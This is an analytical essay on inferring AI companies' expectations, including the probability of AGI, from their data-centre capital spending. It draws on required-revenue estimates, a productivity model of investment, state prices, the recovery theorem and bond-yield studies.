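The LessWrong post and Goldman agree almost exactly, partly by luck. The post uses a higher user cost but subtracts the value that older hardware has already lost.

Bain's figure is so much larger mainly because it counts the revenue of the whole AI industry, not just the income of data centre owners. At 25% depreciation, $1.5 trillion a year is enough to maintain a stock worth $6 trillion. To cover depreciation and a 15% return, that stock would have to earn its owners $2.4 trillion a year, less than half of Bain's figure. If AI companies needed as much again for their own costs and profits, customers would have to pay $4.8 trillion a year.

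The LessWrong post needs the same adjustment because it compares the hyperscalers' profit directly with end customers' savings. On Goldman's assumptions, running costs take about 7% of revenue, so a profit of $667 billion requires about $720 billion in revenue. If the AI companies that rent the hardware also need half of what customers pay, customers must spend $1.4 trillion. The savings needed then rise from 24% of eligible wages to 51%. Meta and Alphabet sell their own AI products and keep both halves, so the right figure for the whole group is somewhere in between.

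Bain's 25% ratio of capex to revenue is also an industry norm, not a requirement for profitability. Cloud companies reached that ratio when computing was a smaller part of their costs, and an industry that spent 40% of its revenue on capex could still be profitable if its other expenses were low. At 40%, Bain's required revenue would fall from $6 trillion to $3.75 trillion.

### How long the chips last

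Depreciation is the largest line in Goldman's calculation, so the result depends heavily on how long chips keep earning revenue. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a study for Goldman of the assumptions behind AI capex forecasts, puts the economic life of AI chips first among the four assumptions that matter most. It found that small changes in how often companies replace chips change total spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

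In their accounts, Amazon expects its servers and networking equipment to last five to six years, and Alphabet expects about six. But companies choose these figures, and a longer life raises reported profit by spreading the cost over more years. 张 reports that Amazon has told investors such equipment breaks even after about three years, which would leave two or three years of profit. If newer chips made the equipment uncompetitive after three years, Amazon would do little more than recover its money.

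Sceptics consider a three-year life for computing equipment realistic, since Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year. In Goldman's calculation, cutting the equipment's life from five years to three raises yearly depreciation from $276 billion to about $438 billion and required revenue by a third, from $474 billion to about $636 billion.

Prices for used chips are better evidence than accounting rules, because a buyer pays only what she thinks the chip will still earn. Resale prices fit a depreciation rate of about 15%, according to the LessWrong post. At that rate a chip takes more than four years to lose half its value, compared with less than two and a half at the post's main rate of 25%. However, old chips hold their value well when computing is scarce, and it is scarce now. The large cloud companies have raised some prices, according to 张, though 赵颖 sees early signs of downward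 pressure. If these companies' new capacity ends the shortage, old chips may lose value much faster than today's prices imply.

Buildings, however, lower the average depreciation rate. Amazon expects the shell of a data centre to last more than 30 years, long enough for five or six generations of servers. The post's author applies a 25% rate to the whole $2.45 trillion, whereas Goldman's mixture of equipment and buildings loses about 16% of its original cost each year.

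A shorter life would also bring forward the deadline for AGI in the data-centre example. A company that expected three years of use would have to think AGI likely enough within three years rather than six.

### Revenue so far

No company reports revenue from AI in a form that matches these requirements, but Anthropic's sales give some idea of the scale. In July Cahn repeated a rumour that Anthropic's revenue was running at $60 billion a year, and gave the company's growth as one reason he saw a clearer path to paying for the data centres than when he began. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that the company's securities filing that month showed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter. That is a yearly rate of $68 billion, or about 5% of the $1.4 trillion that customers would have to spend to meet the LessWrong post's requirement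 and cover the AI companies' own costs. Sales by OpenAI and others add to the total, but the cloud companies' revenue from renting computing to Anthropic does not, because that money comes from Anthropic's customers or investors.

Today's revenue should also be compared with spending on the hardware that earns it. Goldman counts $633 billion of AI capex from 2023 to 2025. At 27 cents of revenue a year per dollar of capex, that spending would require about $170 billion a year, far less than the figures for 2028 or 2031. 张 reports that the bank's analysts think the hyperscalers are almost certainly earning more than 15% on their existing capex, so the doubt is about the much larger purchases of 2026 and later.

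Contracts offer some reassurance about those purchases. By the middle of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had $1.69 trillion of signed but unfulfilled cloud orders, up 152% in a year. Under Goldman's method, the three companies need to earn about $1 trillion from 2028 to 2030, or 59% of that backlog. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet. 赵颖 also reports Goldman's cautions that the backlog includes some non-cloud commitments and that a large part of it comes from a few AI laboratories that can pay only if investors keep funding them.

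Current prices look favourable too. Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented AI chips brings in about $22.9 billion a year, nearly twice the $11.6 billion required in Goldman Sachs's calculation. But prices would have to hold up while capacity multiplies. Goldman expects AI models to process 24 times as many tokens, the small units of text by which vendors often charge, in 2030 as in 2026. If the price per token fell by 90% over the same period, token revenue would rise only 2.4-fold.

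Current profits give an incomplete picture because companies spread the cost of hardware over its life in their accounts. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that capex relative to depreciation had exceeded its dot-com peak. Most of the cost of the newest data centres will therefore appear in later years' results. The report also cites a consensus forecast of $5.3 trillion more capex from the five hyperscalers by 2030, on top of $1.1 trillion over the past five years.

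Analysts at Goldman have reached different conclusions about AI spending. In October 2025, Joseph Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on American productivity would bring owners of capital income worth $8 trillion in present value, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, and judged the spending sustainable (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, Ben Snider expected that the profits needed to justify the capex would not appear (Fortune, 2026). Capex forecasts have since risen above $5 trillion, the bottom of Briggs's range, though part of that money is not for AI and part of the income from AI will come from outside the United States.

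### From required revenue to belief

Required revenue is a threshold, like the break-even probability, so the same purchase fits many forecasts. Even if the $667 billion figure is exactly right, a company that buys the hardware might be certain of earning its share of $667 billion a year, might expect $1 trillion, or might see a one-in-four chance of $2 trillion and otherwise expect $223 billion, which also averages $667 billion.

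The total may not match any single company's forecast either. J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that individual winners can do very well even if AI disappoints as a whole. If five companies each make a fifth of the investment and each expect to win 40% of the market, each could justify its spending with a market of $333 billion, half the $667 billion actually required. Their shares cannot all be 40%, so some of them must be wrong, but the industry can still invest this much without any company forecasting a $667 billion market.

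Past spending further complicates the inference. The hyperscalers had already spent about half of the $2.45 trillion when the post appeared, and they cannot undo that spending. A company that has become more doubtful about AI may sensibly keep its existing data centres running even if they won't earn back their original cost, and may even add servers to a building that would otherwise stand empty. Its next purchase depends only on how much revenue the new hardware will add.

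Required revenue is also weak evidence that hyperscalers expect AGI. The post's author counts only wages for work that current AI already has the cognitive ability to do. By that definition, 24% savings could come from employers using existing AI more widely, so inferring that hyperscalers expect AGI requires a further argument that present systems will fall short. Bain's larger requirement similarly includes revenue from advertising and self-driving cars, neither of which depends on AI that can do most cognitive work. Whether such products will earn enough is a separate question that depends on how fast customers adopt them and what they pay.

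AGI could also arrive without the revenue. According to the post, models with freely available weights sell for about a twentieth of the price of the leading models and lag them by about eight months. If they kept up, customers might get AGI cheaply and the hyperscalers might never recover their costs. A company that thought AGI was likely but expected to have little pricing power would then have a reason to spend less.

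## A full model that infers expected productivity from investment

Required revenue shows what the hardware has to earn, but not what the companies think has changed since 2022 to make such earnings possible. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer that change from the spending. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72. They conclude that the hyperscalers are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen by a factor of about 2.7. Their model is the most explicit published attempt to infer beliefs from AI capex, so a reader can check which numbers come from the spending and which they supplied themselves.

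### How the model works

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector

output = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is the capital stock, z is productivity and α is capital's share of income, which the authors set at one third. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both K and z doubles it. Extra capital therefore earns less and less unless productivity rises too.

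In the model, AI productivity normally stays constant, but each year there is a probability p of a boom that multiplies it by e^ξ, where ξ measures the size of the boom. If ξ is 0.99, for example, productivity rises to 2.69 times its previous level.

A company must choose next year's capital before it knows whether a boom will come. It keeps buying until the last dollar of capital earns, on average, exactly its user cost (the required return r plus the depreciation rate δ). Economists call this the first-order condition:

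α × (z ÷ K)^(1−α) × Ω(p) = r + δ

The term Ω(p) measures how much the chance of a boom adds to what capital is likely to earn:

Ω(p) = 1 − p + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

If p is zero, Ω is 1 and only present productivity matters. The authors set r at 15% and δ at 25%, the rates that the LessWrong post also uses. Solving for K gives the amount of capital the company wants:

K = z × (α × Ω(p) ÷ (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

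In the data-centre example, the company could only accept or refuse, so its purchase gave a lower limit for p. Here the company chooses how much to invest, and the last dollar just breaks even, so the amount gives an equation instead of a limit. The equation has two unknowns, the size of the boom and its probability, so it can determine one only if the other is known.

The authors next compare the capital that companies want before and after a boom:

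K after ÷ K before = e^ξ × (Ω(new p) ÷ Ω(old p))^(1/(1−α))

The user cost appears in both amounts and cancels in their ratio, so an analyst can estimate the boom without knowing the return investors require. This works only if the required return has stayed the same. If it had fallen from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital even with no gain in productivity. The paper argues that the required return has, if anything, risen.

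### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.69

The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace the 25% of their capital that depreciated, they owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. The paper puts their spending at $226 billion in 2024, $381 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, a total of $2,452 billion. The 2027 figure is the paper's own estimate from contracts, leases and revenue targets, because no company had given guidance for that year.

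They assume that the boom happened before 2024, that the companies caught up with it in a single year and that they then replaced only what wore out for three years. They also assume that companies saw almost no chance of another boom during this period. Ω is then 1 throughout, and capital rises in proportion to productivity:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + e^ξ − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × e^ξ)

e^ξ = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69

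If the boom were any smaller, the companies would be losing money on their last purchases.

The factor varies considerably with the inputs. The table shows four alternatives, two from the paper and two that apply its formula to other figures.

| Change | Productivity factor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69 | The authors' main result |
| Depreciation of 15% | 2.22 | The authors' appendix |
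| Catch-up in later years | 3.4–5.0 | The authors' slides |
| 2027 capex no higher than 2026 | 2.4 | Their formula, other inputs |
| Half of 2022 capex unrelated to AI, and the same amount every year since | 4.4 | Their formula, other inputs |

The 15% depreciation rate comes from a cost breakdown in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), in which long-lived buildings and power equipment make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus. A lower rate implies that the companies already owned more capital in 2022, so a smaller boom would justify the rest. Wachter and Wachter report the lower factor but keep 2.69, arguing that accounting conventions should not alter a real change in productivity. That is a weak reason to prefer 2.69, because it also depends on a choice of depreciation rate.

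The timing of the spending matters even more. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, the companies should have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $417 billion in each later year, but actual and planned spending starts low and climbs steeply. They acknowledge this mismatch in slides from May 2026 and calculate the higher range in the table.

The starting stock is also uncertain, because the $155 billion includes spending unrelated to AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) says this makes the level of hyperscaler capex hard to interpret. It adds that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres, so capex can miss capacity they use.

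These problems are easier to see company by company. The authors repeat the calculation for each hyperscaler as if it were investing alone:

| Company | Capex in 2022 ($ billions) | Capex in 2024–27 ($ billions) | Productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |

Oracle's factor is three times Amazon's, but that is poor evidence that Oracle's managers are more optimistic about AI. Oracle spent so little in 2022 that any serious entry into the business would produce a large factor. Amazon's is low partly because its starting figure includes warehouse spending.

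### The probabilities that the authors supply

The paper is best known for its growth scenarios, in which AI adds between 5% and 58% to American GDP by 2030. These scenarios require probabilities for further booms, which are not inferred from capex.

For 2029 and 2030, the model assumes a 50% chance each year of another boom of the same size, because an event with two possible outcomes is most uncertain at even odds. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter says even odds are the best way to model the fact that "nobody knows".

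| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI productivity relative to its level before the first boom | AI share of output | GDP added by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 | 39% | 58% |

Assuming a 50% chance of a boom each year favors at least one more boom by 2030, since two such years give a 75% chance of one. Someone who thought at least one boom was as likely as none would use about 29% a year, which would put the probability of the singularity scenario under 9%. Readers can try other inputs in Wachter and Wachter's *AI transition calculator*, a spreadsheet that accompanies the paper.

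The paper supports its 50% with AGI forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date was about 2028, and from a survey in which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Those forecasts go into the model, so anyone who treats the 50% as new evidence about AGI is counting them twice.

After 2030 the yearly chance of a boom falls to 4%, which the authors derive from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500 index of large American companies are about 1.06% of the price. Long-term inflation-protected government bonds yield 2.7%, and the authors assume that shareholders require 5 percentage points more, or about 8%. Dividends provide about 1 percentage point of that return, so growth must provide about 7. A boom adds 169% to productivity, so a 4% chance of one each year gives average growth of about 7%.

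That result depends on the assumed 5 points. With 3 points instead, the probability would be under 3%. The calculation also attributes all of the market's expected dividend growth to AI booms, though companies would presumably have grown somewhat without them.

In the moderate scenario, capex falls to $441 billion a year, less than half the 2027 estimate, even though the first boom was real. A sharp cut in spending would therefore not prove that the managers had been wrong about AI, since they might have finished catching up.

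### A small certain gain or a large unlikely one

The factor of 2.69 depends on the assumption that companies were responding to a boom that had already happened. But the chance of a future boom also raises investment, and it could have done so in 2024. In the paper's scenarios, the move to even odds in 2028 raises the capital that companies want from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion before any second boom has arrived.

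Suppose that AI productivity has not changed at all and that the whole 2.69-fold rise in capital comes from Ω. Wachter and Wachter do not consider this case, but their equations give the answer. With α at one third, capital rises with Ω to the power 3/2, so Ω must be 2.69^(2/3), or 1.93. For a tenfold boom, e^((1−α)ξ) is 10^(2/3), or 4.64. Therefore

1.93 = 1 − p + 4.64p

and p is 0.93 ÷ 3.64, or about 26%. The same steps work for a boom of any size:

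| Boom that the company expects next year | Probability that explains the investment |
|---|---|
| 2.69-fold | 100% |
| Fivefold | 49% |
| Tenfold | 26% |
| Hundredfold | 4.5% |
| Thousandfold | 0.9% |

All these beliefs lead to the same capital stock as a 2.69-fold boom that has already happened. A doubling of productivity that has already happened, combined with a 6% chance of a tenfold boom, would lead to it too. As with required revenue, we can infer only an average over the possible outcomes.

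Each probability applies to a single year. If a company expected a 26% chance of a tenfold boom every year forever, its value in the model would be infinite. For the value to stay finite at a required return of 15%, the permanent annual chance must be below 1.7% for a tenfold boom and below 8.9% for a 2.69-fold boom. The authors' 50% exceeds both limits, so they apply it to only two years. An analyst could similarly restrict higher probabilities to 2024–27.

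The yearly figures contain more information than the four-year total, but they may not settle the matter. Capital at the end of each year is that year's capex plus what remained of the old stock. The last two columns below apply the paper's equation for K, attributing all the growth either to productivity gains that have already happened or to rising hopes of a tenfold boom.

| Year | Capex ($ billions) | Capital at year end ($ billions) | Productivity if gains have already happened (start = 1) | Chance of a tenfold boom next year if they have not |
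|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 691 | 1.1 | 2% |
| 2025 | 381 | 899 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 2026 | 755 | 1,429 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 2,162 | 3.5 | 36% |

Both explanations reproduce the actual and planned spending exactly. They describe very different companies, one responding to what its customers already buy and the other making a growing bet on a breakthrough.

The authors list this problem, "boom-size vs. boom-probability conflation", among the caveats in their slides, and point to supply agreements and contracts that anticipate later demand. In the paper they expect that allowing for it would make the estimated boom somewhat smaller, and in the slides they conclude that other corrections outweigh it. But the equations allow a large correction, because the boom that has already happened can shrink to nothing.

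Descriptions of the result differ on whether companies are responding to a past boom or betting on a future one, and only a bet on the future needs a probability. On the conference call, Jessica Wachter spoke of companies catching up with a boom that had "essentially already occurred", but later said that the 2.7-fold increase "should happen by 2030". Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes the investment as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years.

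Productivity statistics offer some help in judging whether companies are building for a boom they expect or catching up with one that has already happened. In the model, a 2.69-fold boom raises the AI sector's output by 93% at once, before companies add any capital. The sector started at about 3% of the economy, so a boom before 2024 should already have added nearly 3% to GDP. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) sees the beginnings of a gain but calls the signs debatable and not large. This evidence is limited because the hyperscalers sell worldwide and official statistics may be slow to capture what AI produces, but it fits an expected boom better than a past one.

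The part of the paper on interest rates includes a state weight, because investors value an extra dollar less after a boom, when they are already richer. At the paper's preferred level of risk aversion, the formula implies that a dollar after another boom would be worth about 85 cents in the moderate scenario and 46 cents in the singularity scenario, relative to a dollar without one. The investment equation instead uses the same 15% return whether or not a boom comes. If the companies' owners value money as the paper's investors do, the probabilities behind the purchases must be higher than those in the tables.

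### Objections and replies

Wachter and Wachter say that they estimate what managers believe, and that managers may be caught up in a bubble. They cite the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s and write that if the boom does not materialise, the build-out will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. On the call, a listener objected that the paper assumes the investments are rational. Jessica Wachter agreed and defended the assumption, pointing out that the largest American companies have allocated capital quite successfully over the past 20 years. That record makes it plausible that managers are trying to earn a return, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge a technology with so little history.

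One objection is that each company may be investing as if it will win the race. The paper responds by citing its factors for individual companies, which are all at least 2. These show that the aggregate result does not come from one company, but they leave the objection largely unanswered. The model counts anything that makes capital earn more as productivity, so a company that expected to double its sales at its rivals' expense would also show a high factor.

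Other considerations suggest the estimate is too low. Cautious managers may invest less than they should, and firms with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices up. In either case, the same spending would imply a larger expected boom. The estimate also excludes SpaceX's AI business and smaller owners of data centres, whose capex has grown from almost nothing since 2022.

The model also assumes that companies can finance whatever they want to build. That was reasonable while they paid for data centres out of their own cash, but Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. If lenders or suppliers keep companies from getting all the capital they want, the estimate understates their expectations. If companies expect a government rescue, the estimate overstates their expectations, because they need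 less productivity to justify the same risk. Jessica Wachter confirmed on the call that the model does not allow for a rescue.

The most substantial published assessment is *Brief #13* by Windfall Trust, an organisation that follows the economics of AI. It accepts the investment data as a good measure of the companies' beliefs, but agrees with the paper that those beliefs may be wrong. It considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as unlikely extremes, although the model gives those two a combined probability of 75%. The brief and the paper disagree only about the coin flips, which capex cannot settle. The brief also points out that the paper covers only the upside of AI, so it has no scenario in which AI destroys the value of the companies that build it.

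### Why there is no AGI probability in the result

The paper supports the claim that, if the companies are investing sensibly and their required return has not fallen much, they must expect each unit of AI capital to be far more productive, on average, than it was in 2022. The estimates in the tables range from about two to five times the 2022 level for the group. Even the moderate scenario adds much more to the economy than Acemoglu's forecast of less than 1% over ten years. This is useful evidence against the idea that managers privately expect AI to make little difference.

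The model provides much less information about AGI, which it does not include. A boom is any jump in what AI capital can produce, and it could come from cheaper computing, better advertising, or a system that does most cognitive work. The singularity scenario consists of two further booms, and the paper does not specify what AI could do in it.

The paper comes closest to discussing AGI when it considers Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It interprets this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the AI sector's output in the model at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take roughly three further booms. The window chosen for the model allows at most two by 2030, so the model assigns zero probability to Amodei's scenario by then, regardless of what hyperscalers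 believe.

An analyst could add AGI to the model by assuming how large a boom it would cause. If AGI explained all the extra investment, the implied chance of AGI in the coming year would be 26% for a tenfold boom and 4.5% for a hundredfold boom. If companies were only catching up with AI that already exists, their investment would be compatible with no chance of AGI that year.

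## Risk-neutral and real-world probabilities

A state weight of 1/8 or 8 greatly changes the belief an analyst would infer from a purchase, so the analyst needs a way to choose the weight. Analysts can calculate it from the wealth people expect to have after AGI, or estimate it from market prices. Both methods have a large literature, and a few economists have now applied them to AI.

### The price of a dollar in one outcome

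Suppose a market sold two tickets. One pays a dollar in five years if AGI has arrived by then, and the other pays a dollar if it has not. The price of each ticket is called a state price. Anyone who holds both tickets is certain to receive a dollar in five years, so the two together must cost the same as a safe bond that pays a dollar then, which is 82.2 cents at a safe interest rate of 4%.

How the 82.2 cents divides between the tickets depends on beliefs and on the value of money:

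state price = belief × value of money in that outcome, discounted to today

In *Misspecified Recovery*, Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2015) write an outcome's state price as q = s × p, where p is the outcome's probability. The factor s combines the discount for waiting with the value of money in that outcome. Economists call it the stochastic discount factor because the discount varies with the outcome.

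Say the AGI ticket costs 9.7 cents and the other costs 72.5 cents. Dividing each price by the total gives 11.8% and 88.2%, which are the risk-neutral probabilities. The real-world probability is the belief with no adjustment for risk, and these prices fit many different ones:

| Real-world probability of AGI | s with AGI | s without AGI | State weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | 0.19 | 1.50 | 1/8 |
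| 11.8% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1.6% | 5.90 | 0.74 | 8 |

### What a value-maximising company acts on

If the data centre in the example pays out after five years, it returns 487 with AGI or 73 without it. Owning 487 AGI tickets and 73 no-AGI tickets would give the same payoffs, and they would cost 47 and 53, or 100 in total. Building the data centre therefore makes shareholders richer only if it costs less than 100. Even a manager who is 90% sure of AGI should refuse to pay 110 for it, because shareholders could buy the same payoffs in the market for 100. Her company's decision therefore depends on the market's risk-neutral probability of 11.8%, not on her own estimate.

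Nobody sells such tickets, so in practice a company forecasts the returns and discounts them at the rate that investors require for similar risks. This puts the adjustment for risk in the discount rate instead of the probability. If investors believe the probability is 51.6%, the data centre's expected payment is 286, and those who pay 100 for it require a return of 23.4% a year. If they believe it is 1.6%, the expected payment is 80, and those who pay 100 accept an expected loss of 4.4% a year, just as people accept an expected loss when they insure a house.

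A required return therefore contains an assumption about the state weight. If the whole gap between Wachter and Wachter's 15% required return and the 4% safe return compensated investors for the risk that AGI does not arrive, the break-even belief for the data centre would be 31% and the state weight about 0.3. But some of the gap must compensate for other risks, and companies' hurdle rates can differ from the returns investors require.

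### Risk aversion as a source of the weight

An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already rich. The most common way to express this is constant relative risk aversion, in which the value of an extra dollar is c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ measures risk aversion. The state weight is then

w = (consumption with AGI ÷ consumption without it)^(−γ)

With γ = 3, the weight is 2^(−3), or 1/8, if AGI doubles the owners' consumption. Dividing the risk-neutral odds of 2/15 by this weight gives odds of 16/15, which raises the break-even belief from 11.8% to 51.6%. If AGI instead halves their consumption, the weight is 8, the odds fall to 1/60, and the break-even belief falls to 1.6%.

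Owners can also use the conversion to get from a belief to a decision. Suppose they give AGI a 30% chance, which is odds of 3/7. They should reject the data centre if AGI would double their consumption, since their risk-neutral probability is then 5.1%, but buy it if AGI would halve their consumption, which raises that probability to 77.4%.

The result is sensitive to γ, on which economists do not agree:

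| Risk aversion (γ) | Break-even belief if AGI doubles consumption | Break-even belief if AGI halves consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 34.8% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 51.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 0.8% |

People who are unsure whether AGI would make them better or worse off should act more like those who expect to lose. With γ = 3 and an even chance of doubling or halving, the average weight is just over 4, provided the data centre pays the same in both cases. The break-even belief is then 3.2%, which is much closer to the 1.6% for people who expect to lose than to the 51.6% for people who expect to gain.

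### Shareholders, workers and founders

A shareholder who lives on dividends and capital gains probably belongs in the column where consumption rises, because AGI that replaced labour would shift income towards capital. Recent share returns offer some support. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models, and sorted companies by how closely their share prices had moved with it. From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed fifth subsequently returned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the least exposed fifth.

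Investors normally demand high average returns on assets that do well when they are rich, and accept low returns on assets that protect them in bad times. High returns on AI-exposed shares therefore suggest that the investors who set prices see growth in AI as good news for themselves. But a gap of 0.6 points a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is too much to be a plausible reward for risk. Borri and colleagues say that investors may have been revising their forecasts of which companies AI would help. The gap was smaller, at 0.343 points, outside the weeks of major model releases.

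A worker with few shares is more likely to be in the column where consumption falls. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, applied a similar method to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with outside tools, and compared the results with 34.8 million American job advertisements. A company one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and the difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Advertised wages did not decline. These changes are much smaller than a halving of anyone's consumption, though AGI could do far more than today's agents. Workers matter to the inference because many own shares through pension funds, and a shareholder whose salary is her main asset may have a weight above 1.

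The formula gives extreme results for founders. If AGI would raise a founder's consumption tenfold, her weight at γ = 3 is 1/1000, and she should buy the data centre only if she is at least 99.3% sure of AGI. If she buys with less confidence, she may already consume as much as she wants or care more about building AGI than about consumption, and the formula is then a poor guide to her belief.

### AI shares as insurance

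If AGI threatens people's wages, they can hold shares in AI companies as insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) works out how this would affect share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest. Chen warns in the preface that a proposition about households blocking AI development is incorrect as written, but the results on share prices do not depend on it.

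In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 75% of what it consumed before. With risk aversion of 4, the household values a dollar after the singularity about 3.2 times as much as a dollar before it (0.75^(−4)). AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so the household bids up their price.

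| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price ÷ dividend, AI shares | Price ÷ dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance is enough to give AI shares twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares. The corresponding risk-neutral probability is about 3.1% a year, so an analyst who ignored the insurance motive would overstate the household's belief threefold. Extinction risk narrows the gap because shareholders who die can't benefit from their shares.

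The insurance is incomplete because households cannot buy the private stakes of founders and early investors, or shares in companies that do not yet exist. If they could, they would share in the gains and the premium would largely disappear.

The model does not include capital spending, but it implies that shareholders' fear of AGI could increase such spending, even if they think AGI is unlikely. That fear can push up AI companies' share prices, which lets the companies raise money cheaply and build more data centres.

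The returns that Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found are evidence against this account, since insurance should earn less than other assets on average, especially in years when the disaster does not happen. But the price of insurance also rises as people become more worried, which gives its owners high returns. Just over two years of data is not enough to tell whether the returns were a reward for risk or a result of growing worry.

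### The recovery theorem

Even a complete list of state prices would not separate beliefs from the value of money, for the same reason that the husband's bets did not. Borovička and colleagues show this in two lines, where h is any positive number for each outcome that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = h × p

new discount factor = s ÷ h

Every price stays the same. For example, setting h at 0.032 for AGI and 2.03 for no AGI changes a belief of 51.6% to one of 1.6%.

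Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. If the economy can be in either of two states this year and either of two next year, there are four state prices. From these four prices, the analyst must find six unknowns: two independent probabilities and four discount factors.

In 2015 the financial economist Stephen Ross proved that the problem can be solved if money has a fixed value in each state, so that the discount factor for moving from one state to another depends only on the ratio of their two values and a constant discount for waiting. With two states, four prices can determine the ratio, the discount for waiting and the two unknown probabilities.

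An invented economy that moves between booms and slumps shows how the method works. The analyst sees these prices for a dollar next year:

| State now | Dollar paid in a slump | Dollar paid in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | 76 cents | 15.2 cents |
| Boom | 11.875 cents | 85.5 cents |

Let b be the discount for a year in which the state does not change. The 76 cents is then b times the chance of staying in a slump, so b − 0.76 is b times the chance of leaving it. In the same way, b − 0.855 is b times the chance of leaving a boom. Money loses value on the way into a boom and regains exactly as much on the way back, so when the analyst multiplies the two crossing prices together, the changes in value cancel:

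(b − 0.76) × (b − 0.855) = 0.152 × 0.11875

Only b = 0.95 gives valid probabilities. The chance of staying in a slump is therefore 0.76 ÷ 0.95, or 80%, and the chance of a boom next year is 20%. The risk-neutral probability of a boom, calculated from the same row of prices, is 16.7%. Ross's method gives both the belief and how much less a dollar is worth in a boom (20%), without any survey or record of past booms.

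Borovička and colleagues show that, with constant relative risk aversion, the restriction that makes Ross's recovery method work requires consumption to follow a fixed trend with only temporary departures. AGI is expected to change that trend permanently, which the restriction rules out.

Suppose that every five years there is a 51.6% chance of an advance that permanently doubles consumption, and γ is 3. A second advance would cut the value of money to an eighth again instead of restoring it. The tickets cost 9.7 and 72.5 cents in every period, whatever happened in the one before. An analyst who applied Ross's method would solve

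(b − 0.097) × (b − 0.725) = 0.097 × 0.725

and get b = 0.822 and a probability of 0.097 ÷ 0.822, or 11.8%. The method would report the risk-neutral probability as if it were the belief.

The same problem arose when Borovička and colleagues tried the method on a widely used model of the American economy with lasting changes in consumption. The recovered probabilities were very close to the risk-neutral ones and far from the true ones, implying lower growth and more volatility. Borovička and colleagues present this as a sign of how large the error can be and do not claim to have measured it for the real economy.

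Another remedy they discuss is to assume that investors' beliefs match the actual frequency of events and then estimate that frequency from history. That may be reasonable for recessions, but AGI has never arrived, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency.

### Bond yields around model releases

Share prices mix forecasts of profit with the value of money. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so if the government is sure to pay, the bond's price depends only on the average stochastic discount factor. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* to look for investors' beliefs about AI in bond yields. A yield is the yearly return on a bond held until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

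The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on inflation-protected ones (TIPS) in windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release. Many of these windows overlap, so they used a regression to separate the effects of different releases.

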